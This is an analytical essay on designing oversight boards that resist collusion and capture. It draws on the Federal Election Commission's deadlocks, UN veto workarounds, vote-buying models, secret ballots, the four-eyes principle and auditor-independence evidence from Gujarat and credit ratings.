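Political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes a broader case against supermajorities in *Counting the Many* (2014). When a change needs five votes out of seven, three members who oppose it defeat four who support it. Schwartzberg argues that this gives supporters of the status quo extra weight and so fails to treat members' judgements as equal. A supermajority rule also helps any minority that is large enough, whether or not it deserves protection, including a privileged one defending what it already has. She would rather slow ordinary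 majorities down, through delays and further deliberation, than require larger ones.

Her argument from equality is weaker for an oversight body than for a legislature, because the plant board's members hold their seats to keep the town safe, and none of them has a citizen's right to an equal say in the result. But her argument about the status quo applies fully whenever the dangerous activity is already under way. A company that has started its plant is the kind of privileged minority she has in mind, and a high threshold for closure would give the company extra weight.

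### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces American campaign finance law. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and gave it six commissioners. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the commission needs four votes to open an investigation, issue a rule or approve an enforcement action (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*).

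The threshold is one vote higher than the number of seats a party can hold, so neither party can act alone, even though the law does not say that both must agree. The Congressional Research Service describes the purpose as guarding against partisan enforcement. The rule also lets either party block action, because three refusals leave only three votes, one short of the threshold. Neither party can use the commission to harass the other, but each can protect someone on its own side who has broken the law.

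People who have counted the commission's split votes, in which no position gets four votes, disagree about what the numbers mean. Public Citizen's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* counts individual votes on proposed enforcement, while *Supplemental Responses*, by Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, counts cases. The three were Republican commissioners answering a congressional committee's questions about cases that the FEC had discussed in closed meetings and finished with by May 2023.

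| Period | What the count covers | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Votes on proposed enforcement | 9 of 1,036 (0.9%) |
| 2019 | Votes on proposed enforcement | 132 of 386 (34%) |
| April 2019 to May 2023 | Cases with at least one split vote | 289 of 451 (64%) |
| April 2019 to May 2023 | Cases in which every vote split, apart from votes to close the file | 64 of 451 (14%) |

Cooksey and colleagues argue that the 64% figure exaggerates the problem. Commissioners often propose a motion they know will fail, to put their preferred outcome on record, and then agree on something else. The figure also leaves out 168 cases that the commission settled without a meeting, on a single vote with at least four in agreement. Including them lowers the share of cases with any split vote to 46.7% and the share with only split votes to 10.3%.

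Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who then chaired the commission, gave the opposing view in *Supplementary Responses* (2019). She reported that 16% of cases discussed in closed meetings deadlocked entirely. She gave little credit to majorities for dismissing complaints against people who had done nothing wrong. She objected that Republicans would not proceed when the commission's own lawyers recommended finding reason to believe that someone had broken the law.

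Cooksey and colleagues are right that a single failed motion is a poor measure of deadlock, but Weintraub's point matters more for a body that has to resist collusion. Colluders need to block only the cases that threaten them, so the people who most need watching can be completely protected even when the average rate of deadlock is low.

Neither side disputes that four votes out of six were already necessary in 2003, when splits were rare by the count of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stricter enforcement. Splits became more common because commissioners became less willing to vote with the other party. How often a concurrence rule causes deadlock therefore depends on who fills the seats, and a designer cannot work it out from the rule alone.

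### Four votes from two commissioners

The four-vote threshold stays the same when seats are empty. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) describes how the FEC lost members. One Republican resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice-president. President Trump then removed Weintraub, who called her dismissal illegal. A second Republican resigned at the end of April, which left three commissioners, and a third resigned in October.

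The FEC has lacked a quorum since May 2025, leaving it unable to open investigations, impose fines or write rules. In the twelve months before that, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog has since grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year. The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, in 2008, 2019–20 and 2020, for between six and nine months each time.

The two remaining commissioners are both Democrats. Directive 10, an internal rule from 2007, lets a commission of fewer than four members decide basic administrative matters by majority vote, but a motion fails if everyone in the majority belongs to the same party. According to Garrett, this situation seems to have arisen for the first time in October 2025. The concurrence rule therefore prevents the two commissioners from approving even routine business when they agree.

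Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that by early December 2026 a Senate committee had sent two Republican nominees to the full Senate, ten months after the president nominated them. If the Senate confirms them, the commission will have four members, just enough to cast the four votes it needs to act. Any one commissioner will then be able to block a decision while the other two seats stay empty.

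The delay may end many cases, because nearly a third of the backlog is approaching the five-year statute of limitations, after which the commission can no longer pursue civil penalties. Under these rules, anyone who fears an investigation benefits from an empty seat. The president and senators, who fill the seats, run for office under the laws the FEC enforces.

The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies American voting systems, uses the same design on a smaller scale. It has four members, at most two from one party, and needs three votes to act. NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) reports that the president dismissed its two Democrats in July 2026 and that the last Republican resigned. The Supreme Court had ruled the month before that presidents can more freely remove members of independent agencies. Anyone who can empty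 enough seats on a body with a fixed voting threshold can stop it from acting without persuading or bribing any member.

### Deciding in advance what deadlock means

The simplest way to handle deadlock is to decide its consequences beforehand. The FEC has closed the file in fully deadlocked cases, which leaves the accused in the same position as an acquittal would. A statement on the New Models case, published by the FEC (2022), objects to courts treating a split vote on enforcement as a dismissal. It argues that dismissing a case requires a separate majority vote, and that otherwise less than a majority exercises the commission's full authority. Some commissioners have instead wanted files to close automatically at the first stage unless four members agree on what to do or the commission votes to keep the case open.

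Leaving a case open does not help much if nobody can move it forward. Later commissioners can still take it up, which matters if the deadlock comes from two or three members who will eventually leave. But the time left to act runs down while they wait, and an innocent person may spend five years under suspicion. A better default would end the deadlock by giving the decision to somebody else.

Expiry dates change the outcome of a deadlock without changing any votes. If the plant's licence lasts one year and the board must approve each renewal, the company has to win a vote to keep running. Empty seats then threaten the company too, because a board without enough members cannot renew the licence. A company that once gained from a delayed appointment would have reason to press the ministry to make it.

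If renewing a licence takes five votes out of seven, three members can demand favours every year by threatening to let it lapse, and a competitor might pay them to carry out the threat. Annual renewal is also too slow to deal with a valve that corrodes in the second month. The board would still need an emergency power to stop the plant, with a low voting threshold and a short expiry date. For instance, three members could close the plant for 30 days, after which it would reopen unless the board voted to keep it closed.

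The Security Council has reversed a default to prevent a veto from blocking sanctions. Resolution 2231 (2015) endorsed an agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and provided for the end of earlier UN sanctions. If a state in the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Iran's friends on the Council could not protect it with a veto, because a veto would only block the resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.

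France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025. The resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the UN restored them in September, although Russia and China denied that this was lawful. The procedure prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it also let any permanent member in the agreement restore them alone, by complaining and then vetoing continued relief, whether or not the complaint was justified.

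### Tie-breakers

A tie-breaking vote ends deadlock. The Investigative Reporting Workshop, a journalism centre, reports that several reform groups want to cut the FEC to five members, with at most two from any party and one independent. The House of Representatives passed a bill with this change in March 2021, but Senate Republicans blocked it in June.

A five-member commission that needs three votes to act can resist any two colluding members. But the proposed commission would have two members from each party and one independent, so whenever the parties disagreed, either could pass anything with the independent's vote. The parties would therefore fight hardest over who appointed the independent. The present commission fails because it does too little, while the proposed one could do more, including things it should not do.

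A tie-breaker is harder to corrupt if chosen only after a vote has split. A body could keep a panel of, say, twenty qualified people and draw one by lot when that happens. Colluders would then have to corrupt much of the panel in advance or reach the chosen person in the few days before the tie-breaking vote. The draw has to be public, and no party should control the list, because that party could fill the panel with its friends.

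### Moving the decision to another body

The General Assembly adopted the best-known transfer rule, the Uniting for Peace resolution, in November 1950. Earlier that year, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council, the Council had authorised help for South Korea after the North invaded. The Soviet Union then returned and could veto further action. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

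A transfer rule is useless if the people causing the deadlock can also block the transfer. Uniting for Peace avoids this in two ways. A majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the Assembly without the Council's consent. Nine members of the Council can also call one, and no veto applies because that vote counts as procedural.

In October 1956, when Britain and France were about to attack Egypt over the Suez Canal, they vetoed UN Security Council resolutions calling for restraint. The Council then voted seven to two to summon the General Assembly. Seven votes were enough because the Council had only eleven members at the time. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, and the British and French troops left by the end of the year.

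In February 2022, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine that eleven members supported. Two days later, the same eleven voted to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, over Russia's opposition. The Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but Russia did not withdraw.

In both cases the Assembly could recommend measures but not compel a state to obey. In 1956 the United States also put severe financial pressure on Britain, but nobody had similar leverage over Russia in 2022. Transferring a deadlock to a second body therefore exposes wrongful blocking and lets other states coordinate their response, but it stops the conduct only if that body or someone else can compel compliance. The board of a chlorine plant would do better to send its deadlocks to a court that can order the plant to close.

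A transfer can also make deadlock more common. If the company expects the court to be lenient, its friends on the board have no reason to compromise, since a split vote will send the case to the court. The designer can reduce this risk by limiting transfers to decisions where delay is dangerous, keeping the safer option in force while the second body decides, and setting a deadline for the decision. It also helps if different people appoint the two bodies. Bosnia's three-member presidency, for instance, lets an outvoted member take some decisions to an assembly of that member's own entity or people.

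Since April 2022 the Assembly has also met within ten working days of every Security Council veto to debate it. The debate cannot reverse the veto, and the permanent member that cast it need not attend. But it gives other governments a regular chance to ask for reasons, and they no longer need anyone's permission to hold the debate.

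## How much it costs to buy or pressure enough votes

To judge how safe a board is, a designer needs to know how many colluders it would take and what it would cost to recruit them. A buyer who words the offer carefully can sometimes win a whole board for less than the price of a single overseer, because each member's price depends on how that member expects the others to vote.

### A promise the buyer never has to keep

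*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) explains how this works. Suppose the original plant board of three decides by majority, and each member would lose 10 if the board licensed the dangerous plant. That loss might be the money value of a member's fear for relatives who live nearby. Without a bribe, all three vote no. The company then offers each member 1 for a yes vote, or 11 if that vote is pivotal.

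| Yes votes from the other two | Outcome for a member who votes yes | Outcome for a member who votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 (a loss of 10 and a payment of 11) | 0 |
| 2 | −9 | −10 |

Voting yes leaves a member 1 better off in every row, so all three vote yes. Any two of those votes would have been enough, so nobody is pivotal and the company pays only 3. A single overseer would have cost 11. It does not help if the members promise each other beforehand to vote no, because each still gains by breaking the promise.

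If a licence needs all three votes, each yes vote is pivotal and the company pays 33. A unanimity rule gives no such protection when the company wants the board to do nothing. Suppose the plant is already running, closing it takes all three votes, and each member loses 10 if it stays open. The company makes the same offer to two members, this time for voting against closure. Either vote is enough to keep the plant open, so neither is pivotal, and the company pays 2.

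| Votes needed, out of three | Cost of buying a bad approval | Cost of buying a bad refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 33 | 2 |

The trick works only if the company can bribe one more member than the vote requires, because the spare vote keeps any member from being pivotal. Suppose two members of a board of seven would never take a bribe. If a licence needs four votes, the company can buy the other five members for a total of 5. If the licence needs five votes, all five are pivotal and together cost 55. As Dal Bó points out, a board with some incorruptible members can therefore protect itself by requiring a supermajority instead of unanimity.

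Members must also believe the company would pay the 11 if it came due. Dal Bó assumes it would, as a large corporation might if it expected to deal with many committees and wanted a reputation for keeping its word. A company with one plant and one licence to win would be less convincing. He also cites American data in which interest groups gained benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics. This is consistent with capture being cheap, but also with the spending having little to do with the benefits.

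### What makes the price go up

To carry out its offer, the company must know how each member voted. If it sees only the board's decision, its cheapest option is to promise two members 11 each if the licence passes, which costs 22. The cost is the same if it can see the votes but can make only simple offers, such as 11 for a yes vote regardless of how the others vote. Complicated offers also take longer to explain and invite more argument, which is a drawback when they are illegal.

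The price also rises if voting yes hurts a member even when the licence would have passed anyway, for example because the member feels guilty or risks dismissal by whoever appointed them. The company then has to pay for that harm on every vote it buys.

Members could protect themselves with an enforceable contract under which anyone who votes yes pays the others. Dal Bó suggests that party discipline protects legislators in a similar way. On an oversight body, party discipline could be worse than the vote buying it is meant to prevent, since members who follow a common party line may amount to one party holding several seats.

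Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity after they hear the company's offers. The vote on switching has to be secret, or the company could buy it in the same way. Having this option always prevents the company from capturing the committee for almost nothing, but the price of capture depends on how many members must support the switch. The company has to compensate all three members if any one of them can force the switch, but only one, for opposing it, if all three must agree. Dal Bó accepts that letting any member force unanimity would leave most real committees unable to do much, because it gives everyone a veto.

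### When members cannot read each other's minds

A buyer can capture a body cheaply with a simple offer if members are unsure how strongly their colleagues object. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, study a buyer who publicly offers a fixed sum for each yes vote and wants to be certain of winning. They assume that members respond in whatever stable way is worst for the buyer, so the result does not depend on members failing to coordinate.

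Suppose each of the three members would lose some amount between 0 and 10 if the plant opened, with every amount equally likely, and each member knows only their own loss. If the company makes offers to just two members, it needs both votes, so it has to offer each of them 10 in case their loss is that high, and it spends 20.

The company does better by offering 3 to each of the three members. A member who votes yes risks a loss only if that vote is pivotal, which happens when exactly one of the other two votes yes. Suppose members accept only if their loss would be below about 6.7. Each then votes yes with a probability of two-thirds, so each vote has a four-in-nine chance of being pivotal. A member whose loss is exactly 6.7 has an expected loss of just under 3 from voting yes, and so accepts too. No other cut-off gives a higher expected loss for the member at the cut-off, so the members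 can't hold out, and the company wins all three votes for about 9.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that when a company needs *q* votes, its cheapest strategy is always to bribe at least 3*q*/2 − 1 members, or everyone if the body is smaller than that. For large *q*, this minimum is about 50% more than the votes required. The company bribes more members as their losses become more varied, and it bribes everyone in the example, where any loss from 0 to 10 is equally likely.

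For that case the total cost has a simple formula. Imagine that every member votes yes with the same probability, chosen to make a result of exactly *q* yes votes as likely as possible. The cost is that likelihood multiplied by *q* and by the largest possible loss. The formula also covers blocking, if *q* stands for the number of refusals needed. For a board of seven, it gives these prices:

| Votes needed, out of seven | Cost of buying a bad approval | Cost of buying a bad refusal |
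|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 70.0 | 4.0 |

Adding members makes much less difference. Under majority rule, a board of three costs 8.9 to buy, a board of five 10.4 and a board of nine 13.0, compared with 10 for a single overseer. A larger board requires more bribes, but each member is less likely to cast the deciding vote and so accepts a smaller one. This model assumes that every member can be bought, but extra seats still help if some of the people in them would refuse any bribe.

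*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier draft, examines who should sit on the committee. Appointing members with varied backgrounds can raise or lower the cost of buying the committee's votes, depending on the voting rule. Variety raises the cost when combined with a demanding threshold, so the draft recommends using both. This is good advice for licensing decisions but not for shutdown orders.

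The draft also shows that the company can buy votes for less if it makes its offers public. If it approaches members in private, nobody can see that it has bought spare votes, so each member has to assume that it has paid for only as many as it needs, and demands the full 10. On a board of seven that needs four votes, private offers cost 40, more than three times as much as public ones.

The draft's example is Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who avoided conviction in a 1962 trial and later went to prison for tampering with a jury. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible and offered fairly little. One juror considered Hoffa's support for a promotion enough. Hoffa kept making offers even after a juror had reported him. This resembles the model, but a single juror can prevent a conviction in an American federal trial, so Hoffa may have approached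 several only in case most refused.

A board could use this result to decide how members should report bribes. A member who tells colleagues about an offer may help the company by convincing them that it is buying votes, so telling an investigator first would be safer.

### Buyers with rivals

So far the company has been the only buyer. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) model two buyers who want opposite results, the second of whom sees the first's offers before responding. They find that the first buyer will often pay for more votes than it needs, because the spare votes make its majority harder to break. Members in this model care about how they vote, not about whether their vote decides the result.

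Suppose a board of seven needs four votes to license a plant, and a competitor would pay up to 12 to stop it. If the company buys exactly four members, the competitor has to win back only one, so the company must pay each of them 12. If it buys five, the competitor has to win back two and can spend only 6 on each.

| Members the company pays | Members the competitor must win back | Cost if members have no view of their own | Cost if each also wants 5 to drop an objection |
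|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 48 | 68 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 55 |
| 6 | 3 | 24 | 54 |
| 7 | 4 | 21 | 56 |

The company pays every member if they have no view of their own, but only six if each has an objection to overcome. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found that one of the original conditions for when a buyer stops at a bare majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and added an assumption to repair the condition. The correction did not overturn the general point about spare votes.

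Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the theory with participants who played rival lobbies competing for votes in a seven-member legislature. The participants bought supermajorities and mostly responded to changes in the stakes and in legislators' views as the theory predicts. The theory was less accurate about the exact number and size of their bribes, and even less accurate when both lobbies moved at once. A computer cast the legislators' votes according to fixed rules, so the experiment tested how people buy votes but not how they sell them.

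A rival buyer makes capture more expensive, but an oversight body can't count on having one. A competitor may have 12 to spend on stopping a safe plant, while the people living beside a dangerous one usually have nothing to spend on bribes. In these models, a buyer often does best by paying for more votes than it needs, so investigators can't treat a vote of seven to none as evidence that a board was honest.

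### How many members it takes to deter a bribe

Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume a buyer who will pay whatever it takes to win. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) ask how large a committee must be before bribery stops being worthwhile. In their model, every member must approve a company's project. Members can see whether the project would benefit or harm society, but they also care about money, some more than others. The company doesn't know the project's social value or which members are easiest to bribe.

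A larger committee then deters bribery because the company has more people to pay and must win over the least corruptible of them, who is likely to be harder to buy in a larger group. In one of the paper's examples, the company's gain from approval equals the social harm of the worst possible project, and an average member gives a unit of bribe 25 times the weight of a unit of social harm. A committee of five is enough to deter bribery if members vary widely, with many hard to buy and a few very easy, but it takes 25 if they are all equally corruptible.

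Some of these members may contribute only by making bribery more expensive. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that when studying a project takes effort, only one member does it, and the others vote yes and leave the decision to that member. The company would like to bribe only the informed member but can't tell who it is, so the others act as decoys. Decoys would not work on the plant board, because everybody knows which member understands valves.

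If the committee's membership is secret, the company may not know whom to bribe. In the same example, if the company knows only that the decision-makers come from a pool of 25 experts, a single anonymous reviewer is enough to deter it, because it would have to spread its bribes across the whole pool. A permanent public board can't hide its members, but it could send a disputed report to a reviewer drawn by lot and withhold that person's name until the decision is out.

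Threats are harder to deter than bribes, because a company that wins never has to carry them out. If the company in the example can also credibly threaten to spend as much on punishing members as the licence is worth, the committee needs eight members instead of five, by Name-Correa and Yildirim's formula. As an alternative to a larger committee, Name-Correa and Yildirim suggest shielding members from outsiders, as courts do when they isolate a jury. Shielding may be the better choice for a body with few qualified candidates.

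All these figures assume unanimity, so they apply only to decisions where doing nothing is safe.

### Open or secret votes

If a board publishes how each member voted, the town can dismiss a representative who approved a dangerous plant. But the company that wants to build the plant can also check that it got the votes it paid for, and it can make payment depend on whether a vote was pivotal. Dal Bó's model shows when each effect matters more.

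Suppose again that each of three members loses 10 if the licence passes, and that each would also lose something by being dismissed. With open votes the public dismisses only those who voted yes. With secret votes it can't tell who they were, so it dismisses the whole board if a bad licence passes. These are the resulting costs of buying the board, leaving out token payments:

| Loss from being dismissed | Cost with open votes | Cost with secret votes |
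|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 |

Secret voting makes bribery more expensive as long as the loss from dismissal is less than twice the loss from the bad decision. Above that point, bribery costs the same under secret and open voting. Dal Bó still sees a reason for open voting once fear of dismissal is strong enough, because it lets the public remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones. Under secret voting, the public dismisses all the members and replaces them with people who are no more honest on average.

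This argument assumes that the public can recognise a bad vote. If residents would punish a member for closing a plant that employs them, open voting makes an honest vote riskier for that member. The company can also bribe the people a member answers to. If it promises the town a new swimming pool once the plant opens, for example, the town's member has little to fear from voting yes.

Keeping votes secret is difficult on a small board. A result of three to none reveals how everyone voted, so the board has to hide the count as well. Louis-Sidois and Musolff warn in their 2019 draft that a buyer can exploit even a published count by making payments depend on the margin. A member who loses the vote may also want to say so in public, which on a board of three reveals how the other two voted.

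A board can hold members to account without giving the company proof of how each one voted. It could keep a sealed record of individual votes that only a court or an investigator may open. It could also require anyone who approves a licence to defend the decision in writing. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that this makes votes for a harmful project more expensive to buy, because such a project is harder to justify. In their example, if writing the defence makes the project's harm weigh four times as heavily on each member, three members are enough instead of five.

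For the plant board, open votes make sense if the members' careers depend on people who understand chlorine. Otherwise it would be better to publish the decision and the reasons but seal the votes.

### Outbidding the company

A different approach is to pay overseers more for the truth than anyone would pay them to hide it. In Tirole's model of the production engineer, if hiding a fault saves the worker 100, the worker can offer the engineer up to 100 not to report it. The employer therefore has to offer more than 100 for reporting it. The reward can be smaller if secret payments are wasteful. For example, if the worker has to spend 100 to get a favour worth 60 to the engineer, a reward of just over 60 is enough.

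Rewarding inspectors enough to outweigh a bribe quickly becomes expensive. If a licence is worth 50 million to a company, an inspector's reward for reporting a corroded valve would have to be of the same order. A reward that large would also tempt the inspector to invent faults, so it should depend on evidence that someone else can check, such as the valve itself.

Giving several people the same evidence reduces the reward needed to prevent a bribe. Suppose three members have each seen the valve, silence is worth 100 to the company, and the first to report the fault receives 40. The company must pay each member at least 40 to keep quiet, or 120 in all, which is more than silence is worth. A reward of 40 is therefore enough if any member can report alone, whereas a single witness would have to be offered more than 100.

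Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue for dividing the evidence as well. They assume that regulators serve their own interests and that each offers a corrupt deal the company would accept whatever its circumstances. Under those conditions, splitting the work between competing regulators makes collusion cheaper to prevent.

Suppose one inspector checks a plant's valves and another checks its pipes. Hiding a bad valve is worth 100 to the company if the pipes are sound, but only 30 if the pipe inspector is about to report a leak that will cost the company most of its profit. The valve inspector doesn't know which is true. To be sure of a deal, the valve inspector can't ask for more than 30, so a public reward of 31 is enough to prevent the deal.

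The protection is weaker if the valve inspector would rather gamble and ask for 100. It fails if the two inspectors share information, because they can then agree on how much to demand. Laffont and Martimort therefore offer a good reason to separate inspectors who would otherwise compete, but separation does not protect against two who already collude.

Any reward requires someone to specify in advance which reports deserve it. Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008), in *Safety Nets against Corruption*, point out that this may take too much work when an institution will face many different issues. Such an institution may only be able to decide in advance who has the power to approve or refuse.

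### Whether a second signature helps

Many organisations require two people to approve a payment or a contract, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. In Felgenhauer and Grüner's model, this doubles the price of a corrupt approval. If a company has bribed one official, that official's signature carries no information, so the other is in the same position as someone deciding alone. The company therefore has to pay each official as much as it would pay a sole decision-maker.

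An adviser protects less against bribery than a required second approval does. If each official reads the evidence correctly four times in five, an honest adviser makes the final decision-maker about 47% more expensive to bribe, because two warnings are harder to ignore than one. A required second approval doubles the total price, but it also lets either official block a good project through an honest mistake. Felgenhauer and Grüner conclude that this risk is worth accepting when the stakes are high.

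Laboratory experiments give less reason for confidence. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) added the four-eyes principle to a standard corruption game, and corrupt behaviour increased. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the principle to the people offering bribes. It made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. That result is encouraging because long relationships usually make collusion easier, but it applies to the company's staff, not its overseers. *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff) includes the four-eyes principle in a review of anti-corruption measures that critics consider costly, ineffective or even harmful.

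Research suggests that involving a second person might make dishonesty more likely. In a 2015 experiment by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi, one player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner saw the report, then also rolled in private and reported a number. They earned money only if the two numbers matched. Pairs reported matches nearly five times as often as honest rolling would produce, and about 1.5 times as often as people who rolled and reported both numbers alone.

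Lax checking can also make a supervisor popular. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) let participants report their own performance honestly or cheat for money, and gave each a leader who could choose whether to check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and invested more money with them in a later game. In a second study, this happened when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense.

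These experiments involve small sums and no risk of a chlorine leak, so they can't show how often two safety inspectors would approve a bad valve. But they cast doubt on the assumption that makes a second signature valuable in theory, that the company has to corrupt each person separately. Two people who work side by side and share the gain may help corrupt each other.

A designer who wants two signatures should therefore keep the signers apart. On the plant board, the engineers' inspector and the fire service's inspector could examine the valve on different days and submit their findings before either sees the other's. The board could also change the pairs regularly and make sure neither inspector gains from the plant's output. Field evidence on auditors' pay suggests that who pays the inspectors matters too.

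## Choosing, paying and protecting the members

### Auditors paid by the factories they checked

Since 1996, the factories most likely to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from a private auditor who measures their emissions. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose a customer.

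*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement in 473 factories. The researchers chose 233 of the factories by lot, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. The other 240 factories kept the old system. Engineers then did back-checks, repeating some of the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

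Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their chimneys. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories differ from one another). Most of that reduction came from the worst polluters.

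The trial tested all these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The back-checks were probably essential, because random assignment and a fixed fee remove an auditor's reason to please the factory but don't give the auditor a reason to do the work. Without back-checks, an auditor could invent the figures without visiting the factory and still collect the fee.

### What happened when borrowers paid for their own ratings

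Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes how a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. An honest agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for leniency were years away and too small to threaten an agency's survival.

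The American commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top grade in 2006. That doesn't prove the fees inflated the ratings, because the agencies also misjudged the housing market. Older evidence is more direct. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that in those years Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

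In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, but the final law only required a study. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the agencies' incentive to compete, including by finding better ways to measure risk. That is a real drawback, but the agencies had been competing for customers who wanted high grades. A designer could restore some useful competition by giving more work to the auditors whose findings hold up best in back-checks.

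Credit ratings are harder to back-check than factory emissions. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again the next week, but nobody knows whether a thirty-year loan was safe until the borrower has had time to default. A relief valve can also be rechecked soon after an inspection, since a second inspector can look at the same corrosion.

The companies under supervision can still provide the money, as long as they can't withhold it or choose who receives it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from the companies it licenses, but a company that dislikes its decisions can't take its reactor to another regulator. Every chemical plant in the country could fund the plant board through a levy set by a formula, and the board's members could have salaries that nobody may cut during their terms.

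A levy prevents the company from underfunding the board, but whoever sets the levy's formula still can. For example, in 2010 Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that the Bureau wouldn't have to ask for a budget every year. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the Bureau could draw by almost half.

Members also need a guarantee that the board will pay their legal costs, because a company with many lawyers can ruin a member financially by suing over an honest vote, even if it never wins a case.

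### The next employer

An overseer with a secure salary may still favor a potential future employer. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did, but they did not do the same for the other companies they rated.

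But ambition can also make an overseer stricter. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American investment law, across 284 civil cases. On the whole, their results fit the idea that lawyers who hope for private jobs pursue cases harder to show their skill.

The two findings are compatible, because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who knows how to win, and a lawyer can show that skill by winning against companies. A company that needs a good rating benefits from the rating itself. A rule on later employment should therefore be strictest about jobs with the overseen company, its owners and its suppliers, and can be more relaxed about the rest of the profession.

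American law permanently bars former federal officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled personally. They can still advise a client on that matter privately. A broader ban would close that gap but might leave the plant board with nobody to appoint, since most people who understand chlorine valves work for companies that use chlorine. One solution is to pay members for the years in which they can't work for those companies, and to stop the payments if they do.

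### One appointer with three of five seats

A salary, a career and an appointment can all tie members together. Suppose the minister of industry fills three seats on a board of five, and the town council and the engineers' association fill one each. If the minister's three members vote as the minister wants, they have the following power at each threshold:

| Votes needed, out of five | Can the minister's three pass a decision alone? | Can they block one alone? |
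|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | no, they need one more vote | yes |
| 5 | no, they need both other votes | yes |

Raising the voting threshold limits wrongful approval but doesn't help the other two members act. They have only two votes, and if two votes could pass a decision, any two of the minister's members could pass one too.

Three members appointed by the same minister may count as one vote, though appointees sometimes defy the person who chose them. If each member independently gives in to the minister 90% of the time, the minister gets all three votes 73% of the time. If each gives in half the time, that falls to about 13%. A minister who appoints only two of the three must always win over a member chosen by someone else to get all three votes. The risk is much greater if the minister can also dismiss members, because the minister can then replace anyone who refuses until all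 three agree.

Five separate appointers don't guarantee five independent members. A designer can group the members separately by who appoints them, who pays them, their political party and their likely next employer. Any three members who fall in the same group could control the board. Ties can also form a chain, for example if the hospital's member belongs to the same party as the town's member and hopes to work for the ministry.

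### Sharing out the power to appoint

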